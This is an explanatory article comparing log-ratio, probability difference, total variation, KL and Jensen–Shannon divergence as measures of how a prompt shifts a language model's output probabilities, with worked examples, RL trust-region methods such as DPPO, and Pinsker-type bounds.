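# Choosing a measure of how far a prompt shifts a language model's outputs

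## What does it mean for a prompt to shift a model's outputs?

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Those probabilities depend on the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it writes. An added instruction, a mention of the user's nationality or a reworded question can make one answer more likely and another less likely. Researchers who study bias, safety or reliability often want to measure this change with a single number. The five measures in common use are the log-ratio, the probability difference, the total variation distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. All five are calculated from the same probabilities, but they can rank the same prompts in opposite orders.

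Experiments that need such a number compare a model's output probabilities with and without a change to the prompt. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in medical questions and compared the model's answers before and after. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, asked a model to name the best music album ever, then asked again with a sentence about the user before the question.

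### From prompt to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any text it receives, it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the calculation with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four. The network first produces a score for each token, called a logit, which can be any real number. In the example "all" has a logit of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. A function called softmax then turns the logits u into probabilities:

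probability of token i = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The four exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, and they add up to 7.49. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all four logits would multiply every exponential and their total by the same factor, so the probabilities would not change. A change in one token's logit therefore means little unless we know how the others changed. The formula also never gives a probability of exactly zero, so even a token that no reader would expect has some probability, though it may be one in many billions.

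Because these numbers span such a wide range, software usually supplies them as logarithms. A token logprob is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token at a given position. It is 0 for a token with probability 1 and negative for any other. In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, a model sorts news headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the token "Art" had a logprob of −0.028, which is a probability of 97.23%, and "Sports" had −4.28, or 1.39%. For a headline about a new smartphone, the runner-up token had a logprob of −18.75. The guide prints its probability as 0.0%, but it is about seven in a billion.

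To write a response, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". Once "all" is added, the most probable next token is "the", at 0.77. The probability that the model continues with "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a response of any length is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the prompt and all the tokens before it (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the logprob of a response is the sum of its token logprobs.

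The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as a response gets longer. If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of less than one in a billion, even though none of its tokens is surprising.

The settings for picking tokens also affect the probabilities. The most familiar is temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and lowers "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. In the album experiment, Garcia-Lorite and Merino sampled 50 answers to the same prompt at each of three temperatures. *The Dark Side of the Moon* made up 90% of the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and 82% at 2.0. A comparison of two prompts has to hold such settings fixed, or it mixes their effect with that of the prompts.

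### The two distributions, and what counts as a behaviour

The baseline distribution, P, gives the probability of each model output without the prompt change under study, and the prompted distribution, Q, gives the probability of each output with the change. For a single output x, these probabilities are p(x) and q(x).

The researcher chooses what counts as an "output". *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares an identity prompt with a neutral one at the first token of the answer, so its outputs are all the tokens in the vocabulary, between 33,000 and 152,000 depending on the model. Yang and colleagues use the few answer options to a question. Garcia-Lorite and Merino use whole responses, and count differently worded responses as the same output when they name the same album. The formulas below apply to all of these, but a value calculated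 for one set of outputs does not hold for another.

Most people want to know how often a model refuses or gives the wrong classification, not the probability of one exact wording, and a refusal can be worded in countless ways. A behaviour here means a set of outputs that count as the same kind of act, and its probability is the sum of those outputs' probabilities. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) express the same idea as a yes-or-no test on each output. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled output passes the test. They found many queries for which this probability was above zero but under 1%, so a tester who sampled one output per query would usually miss the behaviour. The test need not concern harm. For example, Dorman and colleagues study how often a small model trained on children's stories produces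 text that is very hard to read.

The probabilities of all the wordings of a behaviour have to be added up before prompts are compared. Suppose that a model has only two ways of refusing, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03, and that a new prompt changes these to 0.06 and 0.01. The total probability of refusing rises from 0.05 to 0.07, an increase by a factor of 1.4. Comparing the wordings separately could hide this increase, because the first becomes three times as likely and the second a third as likely, so the changes appear to cancel.

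The choice of which part of a response to score can matter as much as the choice of formula. Garcia-Lorite and Merino gave a model a set of rules and asked it to classify a borrower whose correct category was "Medium risk". With one wording of the question, the model sometimes answered "High risk" first, worked through the figures and then corrected its answer. These responses were errors when only the first classification was scored, but the same prompt would have scored 100% correct if the full response had been considered.

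### The five measures

A model asked whether a recipe needs more salt might answer "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4 under the baseline prompt. After a change to the prompt, the probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.3. "Yes" is the more probable answer both times, so a researcher who recorded only the top answer would find no effect. Yang and colleagues make the same point with an example in which the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, which a count of flipped answers would miss.

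The **probability difference** is q − p, the signed change in the probability of one output or behaviour. Here it is +0.1 for "yes" and −0.1 for "no". In a thousand answers, we would expect a hundred more to be "yes".

The **log-ratio** is ln(q/p), the logarithm of the factor by which the probability changed. "Yes" became 0.7/0.6 = 1.167 times as likely, and ln 1.167 is 0.154. "No" became 0.75 times as likely, which gives −0.288. For a single token, the log-ratio is the new logprob minus the old one. It is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

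The log-ratios for the two answers differ in size even though they describe the same shift, whereas the changes in log-odds are the same size for both. The log-odds of an answer are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. For "yes" they rise from ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 to ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, a change of +0.442, and for "no" they fall by the same amount. If these are the only two possible answers, the log-odds of "yes" equal its logit minus the logit of "no", because the total in the softmax formula cancels when one probability is divided by the other. If the model also gives some probability to other tokens, this holds after the two answers' probabilities are divided by their sum.

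The remaining measures cover the whole distribution at once. **Total variation distance**, or TV, is half the sum of the absolute probability differences over all outputs:

TV = ½ Σ |q(x) − p(x)|

In the example, TV is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. We halve the sum because it counts each piece of moved probability twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. TV is therefore the share of probability that has to move to turn P into Q.

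**KL divergence** averages log-ratios. KL(Q‖P) takes the log-ratio of Q to P for each output and weights it by the output's probability under Q:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

Seven answers in ten are now "yes", with a log-ratio of 0.154, and three in ten are "no", with −0.288. The average is 0.7 × 0.154 − 0.3 × 0.288, or about 0.0216 nats. It is much smaller than either log-ratio because the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. QuantEcon's online lecture *Statistical Divergence Measures* interprets the quantity as excess surprise, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. KL(Q‖P) is the average extra surprise per answer for someone who still expects P when the answers come from Q.

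The other direction, KL(P‖Q), takes the log-ratio of P to Q and averages it over P. In the example it is 0.0226 nats, almost the same as the first direction. The two can differ much more. QuantEcon computes 0.76 in one direction and 0.34 in the other for a single pair of distributions. Papers vary in which direction they use, so readers need to check which one a reported "KL" refers to. Both directions are zero only when P and Q are identical, and neither has an upper limit. KL becomes infinite if the first distribution gives some probability to an output to which the second gives none. Softmax alone cannot cause this, but the settings for picking tokens can. *Before and After Temperature* (2026) notes that at a temperature of zero all the probability sits on one token, so the KL divergence of the original distribution from the temperature-adjusted one is infinite.

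**Jensen–Shannon divergence**, or JSD, avoids infinities by comparing both distributions with their midpoint M, whose probabilities are the averages of p(x) and q(x):

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The midpoint M here is 0.65 for "yes" and 0.35 for "no". The two KL terms are 0.0054 and 0.0056 nats, so their average, the JSD, is 0.0055 nats. M always gives an output at least half the probability that P or Q gives it, so no log-ratio in the sum can exceed ln 2, and neither can the JSD. If a fair coin decides which of the two prompts the model receives, the JSD is also the average amount of information that one output carries about the coin toss. This can't exceed the 1 bit (ln 2 nats) that the toss itself holds.

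That limit of 1 bit equals ln 2 nats (about 0.693), and papers use both scales. Yang and colleagues put the maximum at 1, as do Garcia-Lorite and Merino, while *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* puts it at ln 2. A JSD of 0.5 is therefore half the maximum in the first two papers and nearly three quarters of it in the third.

| Measure | Describes | Range | Unit | If P and Q trade places | "Yes" from 0.6 to 0.7 |
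|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | one output or behaviour | −1 to 1 | none | changes sign | +0.1 |
| Log-ratio | one output or behaviour | −∞ to ∞ | nats | changes sign | +0.154 |
| Change in log-odds | one output or behaviour | −∞ to ∞ | nats | changes sign | +0.442 |
| TV | whole distribution | 0 to 1 | none | stays the same | 0.1 |
| KL(Q‖P) | whole distribution | 0 to ∞ | nats | becomes KL(P‖Q) | 0.0216 |
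| KL(P‖Q) | whole distribution | 0 to ∞ | nats | becomes KL(Q‖P) | 0.0226 |
| JSD | whole distribution | 0 to ln 2 | nats | stays the same | 0.0055 |

The measures of the whole distribution have no sign. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which compares a small model with the larger one that trains it, uses both kinds of measure and notes that the gap in one token's logprob has a direction, which the JSD discards. TV and JSD would be the same as in the table if "yes" had fallen from 0.7 to 0.6. A researcher who wants to know whether a prompt made refusals more or less common has to measure refusals directly.

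The choice of measure matters a great deal when the starting probabilities are far apart, though it hardly seems to in an example as mild as the one above. Suppose one prompt raises the probability of a behaviour from one in a million to one in a thousand, and another raises that of a different behaviour from 0.5 to 0.7. The first prompt multiplies the probability by 1,000, a log-ratio of 6.9, yet 999 answers in 1,000 still do not show the behaviour. The second multiplies the probability by only 1.4, a log-ratio of 0.34, but changes one answer in five. The first shift is about twenty times as large as the second by log-ratio, but only about 1/200 as large by probability difference.

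## Which measures do rare outputs dominate?

An output that the model almost never produces can have a very large log-ratio and account for nearly all of a KL divergence. It has little effect on total variation distance (TV) and Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) unless the new prompt makes it common. TV, KL and JSD are sums with one term per output, so we can work out how large a single term can become.

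### What one output contributes

Suppose that an output has probability p under the baseline prompt and q under the new one, and that p is very small.

An output's term in total variation (TV) is |q − p|/2, where p is its probability without the prompt and q is its probability with the prompt. When p is tiny, the term is about q/2. If q is 0.02, the term is about 0.01 whether p is one in a million or one in a trillion.

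The log-ratio, ln(q/p), is highly sensitive to small p. For a fixed q, it grows without limit as p shrinks, gaining ln 10, or 2.30 nats, every time p falls by a factor of ten.

Each output contributes q ln(q/p), the log-ratio times q, to KL(Q‖P). This term has no upper limit either, but it grows slowly as p shrinks if q is small. Each tenfold drop in p adds only 0.046 nats when q is 0.02, and 0.0023 nats when q is 0.001.

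KL(P‖Q) weights each output's log ratio by its old probability p, so an output with new probability q contributes p ln(p/q). For a fixed q, this contribution approaches zero as p does, because p shrinks faster than the logarithm grows in magnitude. KL(P‖Q) becomes very large when an output that used to be fairly common almost disappears.

Each output's term in JSD is ½ p ln(p/m) + ½ q ln(q/m), where m is the midpoint (p + q)/2. If p is zero, then m is q/2, so the first half of the term vanishes and the second half is (q/2) ln 2, or about 0.35q. Raising p towards q makes the term smaller, so an output that becomes more likely contributes at most that much.

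A single output's term in a KL divergence can exceed the total, because other outputs' terms can be negative. This cannot happen with TV or JSD, whose terms are never negative.

### Three shifts compared

The table applies the measures to three changes in the probability of a behaviour. The only outcomes in each case are that the behaviour occurs or that it does not. Cases A and B are the two prompts from the end of the previous section. In Case C, a behaviour that was practically impossible now appears in one answer out of fifty.

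| Measure | Case A: 0.000001 to 0.001 | Case B: 0.50 to 0.70 | Case C: 10⁻¹² to 0.02 | Order, largest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 6.91 | 0.34 | 23.7 | C, A, B |
| TV | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.02 | B, C, A |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.0059 | 0.082 | 0.455 | C, B, A |
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.0010 | 0.087 | 0.020 | B, C, A |
| JSD | 0.0003 | 0.021 | 0.0070 | B, C, A |

By TV, JSD and KL(P‖Q), Case B is the largest shift. By KL(Q‖P), Case C is more than five times as large as Case B. We can see where the difference comes from by writing out both directions for Case C:

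KL(Q‖P) = 0.02 × ln(0.02/10⁻¹²) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/1) = 0.4744 − 0.0198 = 0.4546

KL(P‖Q) = 10⁻¹² × ln(10⁻¹²/0.02) + 1 × ln(1/0.98) = −0.00000000002 + 0.0202 = 0.0202

In KL(Q‖P), the behaviour's log-ratio of 23.7 is weighted by 0.02, and this term alone is larger than the final total. In KL(P‖Q), the same log-ratio is weighted by one in a trillion and contributes almost nothing. Nearly all of KL(P‖Q) comes from the other outcome, whose probability fell from almost 1 to 0.98, so the result would be almost the same if the behaviour had started at one in a million.

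Case B has no such extreme. Its KL divergence is 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082 in one direction and 0.5 × 0.511 − 0.5 × 0.336 = 0.087 in the other. Both outcomes are common before and after, so it makes little difference which distribution supplies the weights.

If the behaviour in Case C ends at a probability of 0.02, KL(Q‖P) is larger than in Case B for any starting probability below about 0.00012, so the starting probability does not need to be as low as 10⁻¹².

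Case A shows that a large log-ratio alone does not produce a large KL(Q‖P). Its KL(Q‖P) is fourteen times smaller than Case B's because the behaviour is still rare under the new prompt. For a behaviour with a final probability of 0.001 to match Case B, its initial probability would have to be around 10⁻³⁹, a logprob of about −90. KL(Q‖P) is therefore most sensitive to outputs that were nearly impossible before and are reasonably common now.

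Swapping the two prompts swaps the two KL values. A system prompt that suppresses a behaviour, lowering its probability from 0.02 to 10⁻¹², has a KL(P‖Q) of 0.455 and a KL(Q‖P) of 0.020. If a study includes both prompts that add behaviours and prompts that remove them, either direction will exaggerate one kind of change relative to the other. Averaging the two directions makes the measure symmetric but leaves it without an upper limit. The average is 0.24 for Case C and 0.085 for Case B, so Case C still ranks first.

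### Ratio limits and probability limits in training

Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning have had to choose between a ratio and a probability difference for practical reasons. The model writes answers, a program or a second model grades them, and training makes the tokens in good answers more likely and those in bad answers less likely. Training usually reuses each batch of answers for several updates, so the model gradually moves away from the version that wrote them. If it moves too far, training can become unstable.

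To limit this movement, the standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), divides each token's probability in the current model by its probability in the version that wrote the answer. Once this ratio leaves a fixed range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, the token no longer contributes to updates that would push the ratio further out.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the ratio is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. They give an example with two tokens:

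- A rare token goes from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻². The ratio is 100, far outside the permitted range, but the token has gained less than 0.01 of probability.
- A common token falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.808, just inside the range, but 0.19 of probability has moved to other tokens.

P comes from the older model and Q from the newer one. The rare token's log-ratio is 4.6 and the common token's is −0.21, so the rare token's change is about twenty times as large as the common token's by log-ratio, but only about one-twentieth as large by probability difference.

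TV is exactly half the average of |q/p − 1| over tokens drawn from P. PPO uses this quantity for one sampled token instead of the average. Common tokens make up most samples, so an extreme ratio on a rare token would rarely enter the average, but PPO uses the full ratio whenever that token is sampled.

As a replacement, Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which blocks an update when a divergence passes a threshold. Computing the divergence over a whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version of DPPO distinguishes only two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else, as in the table above. TV is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability.

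A fixed limit on the change in a token's probability allows larger proportional changes for rarer tokens. With a limit of 0.15, a token that began at 0.0001 may become up to 1,501 times as likely, while a token that began at 0.99 may not fall below 0.85 times its old probability. The common token in the example lost 0.19, which exceeds this limit but would be within the limit of 0.2 that Qi and colleagues used in most of their larger experiments. The example therefore overstates what DPPO blocked in practice.

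They also tested a version that limits KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.05. It uses KL(P‖Q), the direction that gives almost no weight to a rare token that becomes more likely. We calculate a value of 0.0095 for the rare token and 0.18 for the common one, so this version also allows the rare token's change and blocks the common one's.

#### Noise between two programs

Training systems generally use one program to write answers and another to compute updates. Rounding errors and small differences in implementation cause the two programs to give slightly different probabilities, even when they run the same model.

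To compare the two measures, Qi and colleagues loaded identical weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, into both programs and plotted the differences for individual tokens. The ratios varied widely for low-probability tokens, while TV was much more stable. Since the weights were the same, none of this variation reflected a real change in the model.

An error in a token's logit changes the token's probability ratio most when the token is rare. Suppose an error adds 0.3 to the logit. A token with a probability of 0.0001 rises to 0.000135, a ratio of 1.35, which is enough to leave PPO's clipping range. A token with a probability of 0.99 rises to 0.9926, a ratio of only 1.003. Both probabilities change by less than 0.003.

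#### Training results

In a first test, Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should eventually reach 100% accuracy. Training collapsed with methods that had no limit on movement, and with a ratio-limited method that measured movement from probabilities recomputed by the training program. Both versions of DPPO remained stable and came close to 100%. The test shows that training needs a limit and that the starting point for measuring movement matters, but it does not isolate the effect of using a ratio rather than a probability difference.

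In one experiment, researchers kept a ratio limit but switched it off for tokens whose old probability was below 0.1, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned considerably faster. Most of the tokens that the full ratio limit had blocked had probabilities below about 0.15. The most frequently blocked tokens in a related model included digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which the model uses when it works through a problem. Removing only the upper limit for rare tokens helped little, and removing only the lower limit gave a fast start but a later decline. Removing both gave the best results.

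In the other experiment, which concerned large changes in probability, the team added one rule to a method that had no limit and normally collapsed. If an answer received a bad grade, the rule blocked updates to any token whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. Blocking these updates, which made up at most 0.5% of the total, kept training stable, but a threshold of 0.8 did not.

The team then ran five larger experiments and tested the models on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. DPPO learned faster and reached higher scores than a ratio-limited method and a method that kept the updates for every token. It also did better when trained on general conversation. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an automatic judge compares pairs of responses, the DPPO model won 80.9% of comparisons after adjustment for length, against 77.1% for the ratio-limited model and 59.4% for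 the model before training. Qi and colleagues took these figures from early in training, because later versions scored lower on AlpacaEval even as their training rewards rose.

#### What carries over to prompts

These experiments compare two versions of a model on the same text, whereas a prompt study compares one version on two texts. The formulas are the same, so the basic argument still applies: a ratio, unlike a probability difference, gives a rare token far more importance than its share of the output. Numerical noise is also a problem in prompt studies. If the baseline and prompted logprobs are collected with different programs, rare tokens may show large log-ratios that have nothing to do with the prompt.

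The training results show which limit helps a model learn, so they do not establish which measure best describes a prompt's effect. They also do not show that rare outputs are unimportant. DPPO works better partly because it allows the probabilities of rare tokens to change a lot, and some of those tokens turned out to be useful for solving problems. In a prompt study, TV could likewise be small even if a rare but dangerous behaviour became a hundred times more likely.

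### Support and criticism since then

In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Fudan University (2026) similarly point out that a ratio limit makes the permitted change proportional to the old probability. With an upper ratio of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.08 may gain at most 0.016, although it has room to gain 0.92. Allowing it to gain 0.40 would require an upper ratio of 6. The same ratio would let a token at 0.8 gain 4.0, far more than the 0.2 it has room to gain, so the ratio would not limit its increase. They instead use a limit on the divergence to derive a separate ratio range for each starting probability. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) adopts DPPO's limit on absolute probability changes directly.

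Most of the later criticism comes from papers that share authors with the original. The critics accept that a ratio is a poor measure of movement but object to other parts of the method.

In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object to the abrupt cut-off because a token's update drops to zero once it crosses DPPO's threshold, and nothing pulls its probability back. They replace the cut-off with a penalty that grows with the square of the probability change, (q − p)². An earlier method used (q − p)²/p, which corresponds to Pearson's chi-squared divergence. Dividing by p makes this measure even more sensitive to rare outputs than KL(Q‖P). Its values for the three cases in the table are about 1.0 for A, 0.16 for B and 400 million for C.

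Yao and colleagues also found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base had a probability of 0.01 or less. One such token has little effect on TV, but many together can account for a noticeable part of it if their probabilities shift consistently.

In six training settings, their penalty matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the alternatives. Ordinary KL and TV penalties did worse, which they attribute to how these penalties affect individual updates, with some bringing the ratio back in and others switching abruptly. Choosing TV to measure a change is therefore a separate decision from choosing a TV penalty to train a model. They also found that training with no limit worked well in some settings, but performance dropped in three of the six, including one where accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.17. This makes a limit less universally necessary than the results of Qi and colleagues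 suggested.

A second criticism is that DPPO uses a divergence to decide whether the model has moved too far, but the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update would move it further. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* that the ratio and the divergence can indicate different directions, because raising one token's probability lowers others.

For example, suppose that the old probabilities of "so", "but" and "if" were 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and are now 0.80, 0.08 and 0.12. "If" is slightly above its old value, so the ratio test would treat any further increase as a move away from the old model. But most of the added probability would come from "so", which is far above its old value. A small increase for "if" would therefore reduce KL(P‖Q), according to the formula that Zhou and colleagues derive. The ratio test and the formula can disagree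 only when there are at least three outcomes. With two, any probability that one outcome gains comes from the other, so the ratio test always gives the correct direction.

Merging the remaining tokens into a single outcome also makes gains and losses among them cancel. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) shows that this reduces TV by exactly the total gain or the total loss within the merged group, whichever is smaller. In the refusal example from the previous section, one wording gained 0.04 and the other lost 0.02. Separately they contribute 0.03 to TV, but as a single behaviour they contribute 0.01, which is less by 0.02, the smaller of the two changes. Qi and colleagues report that merging has little effect if the 20 most probable tokens remain separate, since in one of their training runs these tokens covered 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps.

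In *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise using the same threshold for every position in an answer, because changing an early token affects everything that follows.

### Why a study of personalisation chose JSD

The choice between KL and JSD also came up in a study of prompts, *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. The study used GPT-4o to write pairs of conversations on the same topics. One conversation in each pair contained hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as cultural references, and the other did not. Both ended with a request for five film recommendations.

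The researchers wanted to know which of the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation, carried the influence of the hints. They ran the model on the neutral conversation but replaced its internal state at one layer with the state from the conversation with hints. They then used JSD to measure how much closer this brought the next-token probabilities to those of the conversation with hints.

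They give three reasons for using JSD: it is symmetric, it has an upper limit, and it remains stable when two distributions have little overlap. The last reason mattered most. As in Case C, the first piece of a culturally specific film title may have a substantial probability in one conversation and almost none in the other, which can make KL arbitrarily large. Reversing the direction of KL would not reliably solve the problem, because hints can make some titles appear and others disappear in the same comparison.

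In the high-divergence samples that the researchers inspected, the top 20 tokens in the vocabulary accounted for over 90% of the JSD. These tokens were the beginnings of titles associated with the identity in question, not common function words. Samples with weaker shifts may show a different pattern.

The tokens that contributed heavily to the JSD must have been reasonably likely in at least one of the two conversations, so this concentration does not mean that rare outputs dominated the measure. A token can contribute at most about 0.35 times the larger of its two probabilities. One that stayed below one in a million in both conversations could therefore add no more than 0.00000035.

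The researchers also repeated the ranking of layers with TV and with a symmetric form of KL. Between seven and nine of the top ten layers stayed the same, so the choice of measure made little difference to this result. The way they scored the layers probably contributed to this agreement. For each sample, they calculated the fraction of the distance that the replacement removed, always between 0 and 1, and then averaged these fractions. A sample with a huge KL therefore counted no more than any other, whereas it could have dominated an average of the raw KL values.

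The ranking excludes the 40% of samples with the lowest JSD in each condition, because there was little difference to trace. A shift like Case A, with a JSD of 0.0003, would tend to be among them. We can therefore learn little from the ranking about hints that make a film title a thousand times more likely but still leave it rare.

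## What does a small divergence guarantee about a behaviour?

If the total variation distance (TV) between the baseline and prompted distributions is 0.01, the prompt changed the probability of every behaviour by at most one percentage point. A small KL divergence or Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) gives a similar but weaker guarantee. A rare behaviour can still become thousands of times more likely when any of these three measures is small. Ruling that out requires a limit on the largest log-ratio between the two distributions' probabilities.

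### No behaviour can move by more than TV

Suppose that, at baseline, a model answers a question "yes" with probability 0.50, "no" with probability 0.30 and "unsure" with probability 0.15, and refuses with probability 0.05. A new prompt changes these probabilities to 0.40, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.15. "No" and the refusal gain a total of 0.15, and the other two answers lose the same amount, so TV is 0.15.

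Now take "the model says no or refuses" as the behaviour. Its probability rises from 0.35 to 0.50, which is exactly the TV. No other set of answers can rise further, because adding "yes" or "unsure" would bring in a loss, and dropping "no" or the refusal would leave out a gain. The same argument works for any number of outputs:

TV = the largest value of |Q(S) − P(S)| over all behaviours S

Here P(S) and Q(S) are the behaviour's total probabilities under the two prompts. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, defines TV both as this maximum and as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each output. The set of all outputs that are more likely under one distribution than the other reaches the maximum (*Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, 2024).

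TV is therefore the most that the probability of any behaviour can change, including behaviours that nobody thought to check. Most behaviours change by less. In the example, refusals alone rose by 0.10.

A small TV limits the change in a behaviour's probability but not the log-ratio of its new and old probabilities. A behaviour that starts at probability p can reach p + TV, which makes it 1 + TV/p times as likely. With a TV of 0.001, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million can become 1,001 times as likely, and one with a probability of one in a trillion can become about a billion times as likely.

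For the same reason, a small TV does not imply a small KL unless something keeps the probabilities away from zero. *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proves that KL is at most 2TV²/ε when every probability is at least ε and TV is at most ε/2. These conditions are very strict for a language model. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, the lowest probability cannot exceed 1/152,000, so TV would have to be below about 0.0000033. Ordinary shifts can be much milder than this worst case. When the researchers removed part of the context from a small Qwen model, KL did grow in proportion to TV², but they had mixed a uniform distribution into one of the two distributions they compared, which raises its lowest probabilities.

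### Grouping outputs never increases a divergence

A researcher may have a divergence for all possible outputs but care about only one behaviour. By the data-processing inequality, merging outputs into groups, such as those that show the behaviour and those that don't, never raises TV, KL or JSD. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) explains that grouping loses detail, so someone who sees only an output's group cannot tell two distributions apart better than someone who sees the output itself.

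For KL, the inequality follows from a rule that splits the divergence into two parts:

KL over all outputs = KL over the groups + average KL within the groups

The average weights each group by its probability under the first-named distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the second part cannot raise the total.

The dropped part can be large. In the refusal example from the first section, one wording became more common and the other less common. KL(Q‖P) is 0.0351 nats when we treat the two wordings and everything else as three outcomes, and 0.0038 nats when we merge the two wordings. The remaining 0.0314 nats, about nine-tenths of the divergence, comes from the change in how the model words its refusals rather than how often it refuses.

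The divergence for any behaviour is at most the divergence over all outputs. But a small divergence for one behaviour doesn't guarantee a small divergence over all outputs, because two prompts can produce the same refusal rate and completely different text.

### From KL to TV

Pinsker's inequality converts a KL divergence into a limit on TV, and so into a limit on how far any behaviour can move:

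TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Pinsker's inequality holds for both directions of KL, so a researcher who has both can use the smaller one. Mark Pinsker published a weaker version in 1964, and Canonne reports that Kullback, Csiszár and Kemperman independently found the best possible constant.

The proof in Canonne's note starts with one behaviour that rises from p to q, and merges all other outputs into a single alternative. The divergence between these two-outcome distributions is an integral:

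KL(Q‖P) = ∫ (q − x) / (x(1 − x)) dx, for x from p to q

The product x(1 − x) is never larger than 1/4, so the integrand is at least 4(q − x) and the integral is at least 2(q − p)². The same bound holds when the behaviour's probability falls. For the behaviour whose probability changes the most, the change equals TV, so the two-outcome KL is at least 2TV². By the data-processing inequality, the KL over all outputs is at least as large, and rearranging gives Pinsker's inequality.

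Pinsker's inequality is close to exact for common behaviours and loose for rare ones, because its proof replaces x(1 − x) with 1/4. That replacement is accurate when x is near a half and very inaccurate when x is near zero. At x = 0.001, dividing by x(1 − x) multiplies by about 1,000, while dividing by 1/4 multiplies by only 4. In Case B from the previous section, where a behaviour rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the KL(Q‖P) of 0.082 gives a limit of 0.203, and the actual TV is 0.20. In Case C, where a behaviour rises from one in a trillion to 0.02, the KL(Q‖P) of 0.455 gives a limit of 0.48, which is 24 times the actual change.

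Pinsker's inequality also fails for large divergences. At a KL of 2 nats the limit reaches 1, which TV can never exceed anyway, so beyond that point it rules nothing out. An inequality that Bretagnolle and Huber introduced in 1978, as *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) recounts, avoids this problem:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^−KL)

The proof starts from the overlap of the two distributions, which is the sum of the smaller of p(x) and q(x) over all outputs and equals 1 − TV. The sum of the larger of the two is 1 + TV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these sums, 1 − TV², is at least the square of Σ √(p(x)q(x)). This last sum is the average of √(p/q) over outputs drawn from Q. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which here is −KL(Q‖P)/2, so the sum is at least e^(−KL(Q‖P)/2). Squaring this and combining it with the Cauchy–Schwarz bound gives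 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL(Q‖P)).

At 3 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber limit on TV is 0.975, so the two distributions must still overlap a little. This limit becomes tighter than Pinsker's at about 1.6 nats, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes. Below that, it is looser by at most a factor of √2. *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound* (Koolen, 2020) calculates the best limit on TV that KL alone can give, numerically because there is no simple formula. The resulting curve meets Pinsker's only near zero.

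### From JSD to TV

JSD limits TV from both sides. In nats:

TV²/2 ≤ JSD ≤ TV × ln 2

The left-hand inequality comes from applying Pinsker's inequality to the midpoint distribution M, as *Generative Modeling of Turbulence* (2021) does. M lies halfway between P and Q, so its TV from each is half of TV(P, Q). The JSD is the average of the KL divergences from P to M and from Q to M. Each is at least 2(TV/2)², or TV²/2, so the JSD is too.

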